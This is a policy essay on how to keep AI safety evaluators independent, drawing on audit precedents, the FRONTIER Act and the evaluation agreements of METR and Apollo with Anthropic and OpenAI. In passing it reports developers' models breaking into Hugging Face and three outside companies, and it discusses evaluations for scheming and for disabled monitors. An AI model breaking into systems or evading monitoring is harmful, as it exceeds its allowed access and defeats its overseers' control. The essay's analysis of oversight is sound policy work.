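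The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
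- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from accurate reports because the regulator punished large violations most severely.

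Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one. They had the same qualifications under both systems but different incentives, which is strong evidence that Gujarat didn't mainly need more honest auditors.

It isn't clear how much random assignment contributed, because the researchers introduced it together with central payment and repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues think each part needed the others. Auditors who relied on plants to rehire them would still gain from a reputation for leniency, even if someone sometimes checked their readings. Randomly assigned auditors might still skip the work if the fee didn't cover it. Higher pay alone wouldn't help much if a plant could add a bribe. Evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect, but the researchers didn't design the experiment to measure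 it.

AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, with more capacity than the researchers needed. Repeating a reading was also fairly easy, because two teams can measure the same chimney. A second AI evaluator could repeat a hacking test but couldn't as easily confirm a judgement that a model isn't concealing its goals.

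The engineering colleges also had no reason to be lenient with these plants, since the colleges were not allowed to take them as audit clients. In AI, the people qualified to repeat an evaluation mostly work for the organisations that carry out the original evaluations. Unlike the polluting plants, AI developers also usually face no penalty for a bad report.

### Drawing lots among five evaluators

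Suppose a regulator randomly assigns Anthropic one evaluator each for biological risk, hacking and scheming. For simplicity, assume only SecureBio qualifies for biology and only Irregular for hacking, while METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all qualify for scheming. Anthropic then knows two of its three evaluators before the draw and has a one-in-three chance of guessing the third. If the regulator excludes Apollo for selling a monitoring product, the chance rises to one in two. In Gujarat, a plant guessing among 34 equally likely firms would have been right only about 3% of the time.

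The evaluators can also expect to be chosen again. If the regulator draws again every year, each of the three candidates for the scheming evaluation has about a 70% chance of being chosen at least once in the next three years. With 34 candidates, it would be about 9%. SecureBio would get the biology work every year.

If Anthropic can predict which evaluators the regulator is likely to draw, it has time to build ties with them. Assignment would still help somewhat, whether the regulator chose by lot or on merit, because Anthropic would no longer make the choice. METR couldn't win the job by promising to be gentle, and Anthropic couldn't replace it with Apollo after a harsh report.

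Assigning evaluators to developers achieves less where only one organisation qualifies. In this example, SecureBio is the only qualified biology evaluator, so Anthropic couldn't shop around for a better verdict even if it made the choice itself. The regulator could only stop Anthropic from choosing an unqualified evaluator or none at all. Under an opt-in scheme such as Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse, a developer that disliked its likely evaluator could also decline to join.

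Assigned evaluators still depend on the developer for access. The auditors in Gujarat visited a plant for about a day at a time and brought their own instruments, but evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months need its staff to answer questions and find records. A developer that can't dismiss an evaluator can still answer slowly or show it as little as the rules allow. An evaluator that expects to return next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

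Making audits mandatory doesn't guarantee that companies will take part either. The law in Gujarat let the regulator close plants that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a typical year. Some had closed or said the rule didn't apply to them, but others risked being shut down. Assigning auditors at random made no clear difference to the share of plants that submitted audits.

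The regulator could make the draw less predictable by selecting individual people instead of organisations. If each of five organisations had six qualified staff, it could draw a lead reviewer from 30 names and then build a team with the right specialities. It could use the public accreditation proposed by Brundage and colleagues to identify who is qualified for what. However, the reviewers' employers would still depend on the developer, and a newly assembled team might work badly together. This approach seems better suited to checking another evaluator's draft than to a four-month investigation.

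Barahona and colleagues suggest another compromise for places where a single inspector is politically impossible. The government assigns each driver to a station, but drivers can switch by paying a tax or trading places with another driver. Money would hardly deter a frontier developer, so an AI regulator could instead let a developer change evaluators only after publishing its reasons and the outgoing evaluator's last report. This requirement would draw attention to any criticism a developer was trying to escape, but a developer with a genuine complaint could accept it.

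### Licensed competitors and the FRONTIER Act

Some reformers want to keep competition and make the government responsible for its quality. Gillian Hadfield, a governance scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this approach regulatory markets. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private organisations to achieve it. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these organisations, but can choose which. The licensed organisations compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any that does poor work.

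The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress, would apply a version of this idea. It would license "independent verification organisations" to evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Both Freedman and Hadfield support the bill, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that works on AI assurance.

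Freedman and Hadfield begin their case with the hacking incidents that developers disclosed in July 2026. After OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had entered three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents or forced the companies to disclose them.

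They also argue that a licensed market would build up expertise outside the developers. If the law required verification, engineers and security researchers could make careers in it without joining a frontier lab. Insurers, who now have no trusted outside basis for pricing the risk of a catastrophe, could use the results. Governments would not need to hire every specialist themselves or update every test whenever the models changed.

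This is a good case for requiring verification, and the incidents make it stronger. The case for letting verifiers compete is weaker, because it depends on having enough of them. Freedman and Hadfield say that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and big audit firms already have much of the expertise, so a lack of technical talent isn't the problem. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* is less encouraging about the wider market for testing AI. A very large company that needs an evaluator calls one of a handful of recognised names, and clients can't really tell who can do the work.

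Both accounts could be right if many capable people lack a way to prove their ability. A licence would then increase the number of recognised evaluators faster than the number of competent ones. Clearer liability could also help, since Fathom thinks open-ended legal risk deters organisations from entering the field. But a licence that proves competence wouldn't remove an evaluator's reason to please the company that hires it.

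The proposal also needs enough clients, or each licensed organisation could depend on one or two developers. The Act could reduce this problem by also covering many less advanced AI companies, although they would pay less and need different tests.

New York's garages and Chile's vehicle inspection stations are useful precedents because both are licensed private inspectors that compete for customers under government supervision. In both places, inspectors became more lenient when they had more competitors, despite this supervision. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 checks on its test sites, suspended 109 licences and revoked 66. Chilean officials make unannounced visits to stations every week, and the government has ended three concessions in ten years because stations issued certificates without inspecting the vehicles.

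Freedman and Hadfield could reply that far more people will read a report on OpenAI than will look at a garage's pass rate, which should make leniency riskier. A regulator could also judge verifiers by their results, as the theory of regulatory markets recommends. It can check a garage's work by measuring a car's exhaust again the next day, but several years without a catastrophe wouldn't show whether an AI verifier had been careful or lucky. The regulator would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

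In their article, Freedman and Hadfield don't say who would choose a developer's verifier or who would pay for it. Those details could matter more than the number of licences. If a regulator assigned licensed verifiers and paid them from a common fund, the field could still attract specialists and give insurers something to rely on. Developers could no longer push prices down by switching verifiers, but that seems a small loss given that Gujarat's plants were paying less for audits than the readings cost to take.

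## Can an evaluator be disciplined when nobody could replace it?

Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act and praised the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. The threat of revocation is believable when other firms can take over the work. If SecureBio were the only organisation qualified to assess biological risks, revoking its licence would leave every developer without a biology evaluation, so SecureBio could expect the regulator to hesitate.

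Regulators do shut down audit firms that clients can replace. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) permanently barred BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, after finding serious failures in audits behind more than 1,500 company filings. Its clients had to find new auditors quickly, but they could approach many other small firms. Clients of the largest firms have far fewer alternatives.

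### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002 for destroying Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June, after many clients had already left. The Spokesman-Review later reported that about 28,000 people lost their jobs. The five big accounting firms became four, and GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) reported that those four audited 99% of public companies' sales.

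The Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. A regulator that wrongly excluded an AI evaluator would likewise struggle to rebuild it.

Milder punishment had already failed. In 2001 the SEC fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year, so the fine was less than a day's revenue. It was too small to matter, and the next penalty the authorities imposed destroyed the firm.

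Sloan (2010), a columnist at Fortune, thought the government could instead have split Andersen into a good firm, with the accounting business and new money, and a bad firm that would fail and lose the partners' money. That would have punished the partners and kept the number of firms at five. A split might also work for an AI evaluator if its staff agreed to move to the new organisation. But they could easily go to work for the developers, whereas many of Andersen's people went to its rivals and carried on auditing.

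Three years later, in August 2005, KPMG accepted a deferred prosecution agreement for selling tax shelters, schemes that created artificial losses for rich clients. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets certain conditions. KPMG admitted to a single count of conspiracy and agreed to pay $456 million in three instalments, according to Compliance Week.

The other terms, listed in the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations*, were aimed mostly at the tax business, and KPMG kept its audit clients. The terms barred the firm from any involvement with pre-packaged tax products. A former SEC chairman, Richard Breeden, would monitor the firm for three years, and the tax authorities would monitor its tax practice for two years after that.

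A judge dismissed the charge against KPMG in January 2007. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reported that 16 former partners and two other people still faced trial, accused of helping to cheat the government out of $2.5 billion. Punishing individuals partly failed here, though it looks like a good way to spare an irreplaceable firm. Later that year a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of the defendants because prosecutors had pressured KPMG to stop paying their legal fees.

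### How much the number of firms mattered

Many commentators were sure that KPMG survived because there were only four big firms. In CorpWatch's *KPMG Partners Lucked Out*, a columnist wrote that the government didn't dare file charges that would leave too few big firms. Accounting Today's *Big Four Redux* described the SEC as afraid of another collapse and in talks to prevent one.

The best official evidence comes from William McDonough, the outgoing chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises American auditors. *PCAOB voices concern on 'big four' collapse* reports that a few weeks after the settlement, he admitted that nobody knew how to handle the collapse of a Big Four firm. He thought the failure of KPMG, the smallest of the four, would be catastrophic.

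But McDonough didn't decide whether to prosecute. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, who led the Justice Department, said that convicting an organisation can hurt ordinary workers, and that justice must also serve the economy and the public. According to Rediff (2005), Gonzales and other officials avoided linking the settlement to earlier cases. His concern for the economy could have included the audit market, but he didn't say so.

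Prosecutors had also become more lenient towards companies in general. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale counted 23 deferred prosecution agreements with major American corporations from 2002 to 2005, compared with 11 in the previous ten years, or about five times as many a year. Most of those companies had more than three competitors. After Andersen, the risk that innocent people would lose their jobs was enough to make prosecutors hesitate.

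So fear of a Big Three probably helped KPMG, but the public record doesn't show that this fear decided the outcome. Large audit firms may not have cared much about the reason for that outcome. Sloan predicted in 2010 that Ernst & Young, then in trouble over its audits of the failed bank Lehman Brothers, would be fined but allowed to stay in business. In 2015 the firm settled New York State's lawsuit for $10 million.

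### Why a smaller penalty can deter more

The earlier model of candour helps to show what the regulator loses. With a 10% chance that somebody discovers a softened report, the evaluator was better off being candid only if its reputation was worth more than 8 times a year's access. Suppose discovery also brings a penalty that would cost the evaluator F, and the evaluator thinks there is a probability e that the regulator would really impose it. Using the same hypothetical numbers, candour now pays if

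R > 0.8/q − e × F.

An evaluator might lose 20 from a ban, but if it is irreplaceable, it may think the chance of a ban is only 5%. The threat of a ban then lowers the required reputation from 8 to 7. A penalty of only 2 that the regulator would impose 90% of the time lowers the required reputation from 8 to 6.2.

Better detection lowers the threshold much more. If inspections raised q from 10% to 40%, the threshold would fall to 2 without any penalty and to 0.2 with the small one. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen, but it suggests that a regulator who can't realistically ban anybody should focus on finding out what evaluators did.

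### What audit inspections achieve

Every year, PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 listed clients. They visit smaller firms at least every three years. They pick some of each firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The PCAOB then publishes the faults it found in individual audits, without naming the clients.

There is decent evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Some foreign governments, including China's, refused to let the inspectors in, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors of US-listed foreign companies were more likely to issue going-concern warnings and report serious weaknesses in financial controls if the PCAOB could inspect them. Their clients also seemed to manipulate earnings less.

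Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect audits. DeFond and Lennox mostly avoided this problem in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) by following the same audit firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. It also charged higher fees, presumably because it was doing more work.

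DeFond and Lennox found more of those adverse opinions for clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, which suggests that at least some were deserved and not issued just to please the inspectors. But neither paper can fully separate the effect of inspections from the fear of punishment, because the PCAOB can also fine and expel firms.

Inspection may also raise demand for an auditor's work. Aobdia and Shroff (2017), in *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share*, found that after the PCAOB published inspection reports on foreign auditors, those auditors gained about 4% to 6% in market share over uninspected competitors. A little-known AI evaluator might welcome inspectors for that reason.

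Inspections can drive auditors away, though. More than 600 small auditors left the American market after the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, according to an earlier paper by DeFond and Lennox. Those that left were worse on average, and their clients seem to have got better audits afterwards. A market with thousands of auditors can benefit from such departures, but frontier AI has so few evaluators that losing even one because of the paperwork would be serious.

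### Who could inspect METR or Apollo Research

Nobody currently has the job of disciplining evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB's model. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or hold it to account in other ways. The UK AI Security Institute has the technical knowledge, but it funds METR, so it would be inspecting an organisation it chose to support. CAISI, the American public body, seems a better candidate to oversee American evaluators if it can spare the staff.

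Much of the work of inspecting an evaluator wouldn't require the ability to test a frontier model. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some unflattering claims. An inspector with the drafts, the companies' comments and the redaction requests could list every claim that was removed and find out who wanted it removed. The inspector could also check whether METR dropped flattering claims just as readily. A lawyer or a financial auditor could do most of this.

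The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make such checks possible. Licensed evaluators would have to keep unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the government on request. The bill doesn't mention drafts or correspondence with the developer, so the regulations would need to cover them explicitly. Otherwise, evaluators might discard the most revealing documents before an inspection.

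Judging whether Apollo missed a sign of scheming is much harder, because it requires the same expertise as the evaluation. Most people with that expertise work for Apollo's competitors or for developers. If there were 30 qualified people and an inspection body hired three of them, evaluators would lose a tenth of their expert staff. The bill would let expert panels advise on issuing and revoking licences, which would take less of each expert's time than working for an inspection body. But a panel on scheming would probably include people with a stake in the answer.

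Inspectors can be hired away too. KPMG recruited staff from the PCAOB, and some of them helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI inspectorate with three experts would be easier to compromise than the PCAOB, and losing one expert would weaken it more.

PCAOB inspectors can also compare an audit with written auditing standards. In Fathom's interviews with AI testers, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said that there are no hard standards for sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, another testing company, works out with every client what a good result would be. Without shared standards, an inspector can tell that an evaluator broke its own rules but would struggle to show that those rules were too weak.

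### Whether a second team could repeat the test

The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, which helped catch auditors who lied about pollution. The bill doesn't require a different evaluator to do the extra assessment, so the government would have to insist on a different one, and there may not be another with the right skills.

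Some AI evaluations would be fairly easy to repeat. A second team could run the same hacking tasks on the same version of a model, or reread the same records of agents' behaviour. But the two teams could get different results even if both did good work. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, an evaluator who tries 20 times has about a 12% chance of seeing no success. The inspector would need enough attempts to rule out bad luck before accusing anybody of bad work.

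Other work is hard to repeat. Once Anthropic fixes a flaw that METR found in its monitoring system, another team can't test whether it would have found the same flaw. Developers also replace models quickly, and even the first investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the model involved. To make such work repeatable, a regulator would have to require developers to keep old versions of their models and systems available to a second team for, say, a year.

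### Penalties short of exclusion

Audit regulators already have several ways to punish a firm and keep it working.

| Penalty | Example from auditing | Possible use on an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Private criticism with a deadline | The PCAOB publishes criticism of a firm's quality controls only if the firm hasn't fixed them within 12 months | METR gets a year to improve its rules on redactions |
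| A ban on some services | KPMG gave up pre-packaged tax products | Apollo stops selling its monitoring tool to developers |
| An outside monitor | Breeden watched KPMG | An outsider reads all drafts for two years |
| A ban on new clients | Germany barred EY from new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years after the Wirecard fraud | The evaluator keeps its current developers but can't add any |
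| A ban on individuals | The PCAOB can bar an accountant from working on listed companies' audits | A lead reviewer can't sign reports |

Scarcity changes how well these penalties work. A ban on new clients hardly hurts an evaluator that already works with most of the developers. If only one person at SecureBio could lead a particular test, banning that person would amount to banning SecureBio from doing that test.

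Fines are an awkward way to discipline a nonprofit. A $5 million fine on METR would come out of money donors gave for testing models, and METR has no shareholders to demand better management. A published reprimand would probably worry METR more, since it depends heavily on its reputation.

Appointing a monitor looks most promising. Breeden had run a regulator, and the government needed him to make sure that KPMG kept its promises. A monitor at an AI evaluator could likewise be a retired judge or auditor, so the job wouldn't take up a scarce expert's time.

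The regulator could also prepare for losing an evaluator, which McDonough's remark suggests nobody had done for the Big Four. Each evaluator could name another organisation to take over its files and unfinished work if it lost its licence. The replacement would need some familiarity with the developer's systems, so this would take money and staff time, but it would make the threat of exclusion more believable.

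### What the FRONTIER Act would do to a bad evaluator

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on revocation. It would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to revoke an evaluator's licence on finding, for example, that the evaluator had lost its independence, that its methods were obsolete, or that models it had verified did not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The evaluator could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had failed to make them.

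That exception gives evaluators a good reason to put criticism in writing. It may also encourage them to pad their reports with every weakness they can think of, so they can point to a warning if something later goes wrong.

Compulsory revocation is risky when there are few evaluators. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator within a year of the first licence going to one with capacity for the work. The year's delay helps at the start, but the duty would apply even if there were still only one such evaluator when it ended. Revoking that evaluator's licence could put all of these developers in breach of the law, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and the bill's verification rules don't suspend the duty in that case. An Under Secretary could avoid this by not making the finding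 that requires revocation.

Few smaller penalties are available. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines for developers but none for evaluators. Licensed evaluators would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless someone could prove that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity might attract organisations that fear ruinous claims, but it would remove the threat that Reynolds and Francis thought kept big accounting firms honest.

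The Under Secretary could fix some of this in the regulations, since the bill allows rules on corrective action as well as loss of a licence. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress each year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed evaluators. These reports would be a good basis for deciding when there are enough evaluators to make revocation a realistic threat.

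### Anthropic's draft without licences

Anthropic circulated a much lighter proposal in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, developers could pay evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

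Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence or meet any standards, so they could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft also wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The vehicle inspectors in New York and Chile give that prediction some support, even though they could lose their licences.

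Registration has advantages when there are few evaluators. It would let new ones start quickly, and a hostile official couldn't silence one by taking away its licence. A reasonable compromise would be to register evaluators now and add standards as the field grows, but Anthropic's draft would leave adding the standards to Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, objected that a bill overriding state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

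The lack of standards also affects the government's ability to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator missed the danger or played it down, the department might have no case to bring.

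Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic eventually wanted, and that the company would revise it to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. With that change, there would at least be someone who could set the standards. But if California, New York and Illinois each wrote their own, evaluators would have to meet all three, and Accenture could afford that much more easily than a small specialist nonprofit.

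## Can contracts or laws take access and publication out of the developer's hands?

Even if California, New York and Illinois all set good standards for evaluators, a developer could still turn a particular evaluator away or show it very little. A developer can hold four separate powers over an evaluator: to admit it, to decide what it sees, to edit what it publishes, and to end the relationship. Giving up one of these powers may not help much if the developer keeps the others. For example, an evaluator that is free to publish will have little to report if the developer shows it little. Even with full access, an evaluator may be unable to explain its conclusions if the developer can edit what it publishes.

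### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR staff have broad access, with internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the main terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, although a bank can't remove its examiners.

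Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The assessors' access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. For its first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

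METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

METR may well learn more from one big training run with good records than from a quick look at ten. But if it found signs of a problem in another run, it would presumably have to ask OpenAI to widen the agreement. At Anthropic, METR's staff should find it easier to follow a lead from one project to the next.

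OpenAI also has more control over what Apollo publishes. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and will list the questions it couldn't assess.

Under a stranger rule, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes some sense, because employees can be mistaken, and OpenAI can be held responsible for a formal statement that turns out to be false. Financial auditors also ask managers for written statements.

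But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo needs the monitor's logs to check the claim, and it may not have access to the right ones. OpenAI could then keep the finding out of the report without redacting anything. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This should discourage OpenAI from refusing too often.

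| Power | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four |
| What the evaluator sees | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | What OpenAI provides for each agreed evaluation |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories | For Apollo, redactions of confidential evidence and a restriction on using staff conversations |
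| Ending the relationship | No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR | Apollo's pilot ends after four months, and OpenAI need not renew it |

The two companies differ most on access and publication. They are much the same on admission, where a developer can welcome one evaluator and refuse another. On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei promised to embed evaluators, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing.

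### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman promised employee-like access in September, but Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November agreements don't provide it. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible because the Accord commits the company to much less. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from it. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the agreements' conditions unacceptable.

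The critics seem right about the gap, because OpenAI's own safety staff presumably don't need a formal attestation before writing down what a colleague told them. In OpenAI's defence, it calls the pilot a first phase, and it let evaluators in voluntarily. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the pledge.

Two months after Altman's public promise, OpenAI signed narrower agreements. Nobody outside the company could make it deliver what he had promised, and so far the main consequence has been criticism.

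### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what an evaluator can do with deep access and limited control over publication. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, models could improve faster than people can check them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR took no payment, and it used most of its free model access for data analysis. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR saw performance data for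 unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

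Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to these tests than its competitors' are. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

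METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would have made about 1.2 units of progress without it. METR was very unsure of this share and thought other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

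METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, less than a year away. METR's report could therefore affect how urgently governments act, so it matters whether anyone else can check it.

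METR's access had already exposed a difference between what Anthropic wrote in private and in public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also found it plausible that the overall figure was above two.

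METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it made the company look further from the threshold than the figure itself would have. An evaluator with only the public version couldn't have noticed this. Anthropic also let METR publish the criticism.

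### What Anthropic removed

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

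The main conclusion reached the public despite the redactions, though Anthropic might have preferred to keep it quiet. AP (2026) reported the doubling on the day METR published. But the redactions do prevent readers from judging how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

This matters more than usual because much of the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain. Independent experts might weigh it differently, so their views could be especially useful.

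The right to redact any non-public information was also much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced in October, probably because METR had started work two months before the announcement. Another METR review, published in October, had also started before the announcement, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they expected different terms to govern future work. An assessment that starts under the new terms will be a better test of them.

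The October categories might not have saved much of this evidence. Staff numbers don't reveal how a model is designed, for instance, but some information about training might. A developer can also interpret "model architecture" broadly. METR could object in public but couldn't reveal the disputed text, and the terms Anthropic has described don't assign anyone else to settle the dispute.

Some earlier redactions did less damage. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato listed what was missing from the published report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. None of it affected METR's conclusions. METR knew much less about developers' internal workings then, so it had less confidential information to leave out. As evaluators gain access, more of their reasoning will rest on confidential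 evidence, and the right to redact could become a serious obstacle.

Withholding evidence also hinders science, because researchers need to see one another's evidence to develop better methods. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims about safety and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat an analysis of data they haven't seen. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

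Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This reason deserves some weight, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI research twice as fast, publishing them could speed up the whole industry just as its chief executive is calling for a slower pace. But the same secrets are valuable to Anthropic as a business, so it has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell which decided a doubtful case.

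### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic. He gave the company a week to provide the full report or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't share the report or the omitted information, because it was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The letter gave this one reason for all the redactions. White also accepted that withholding the information made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

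Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

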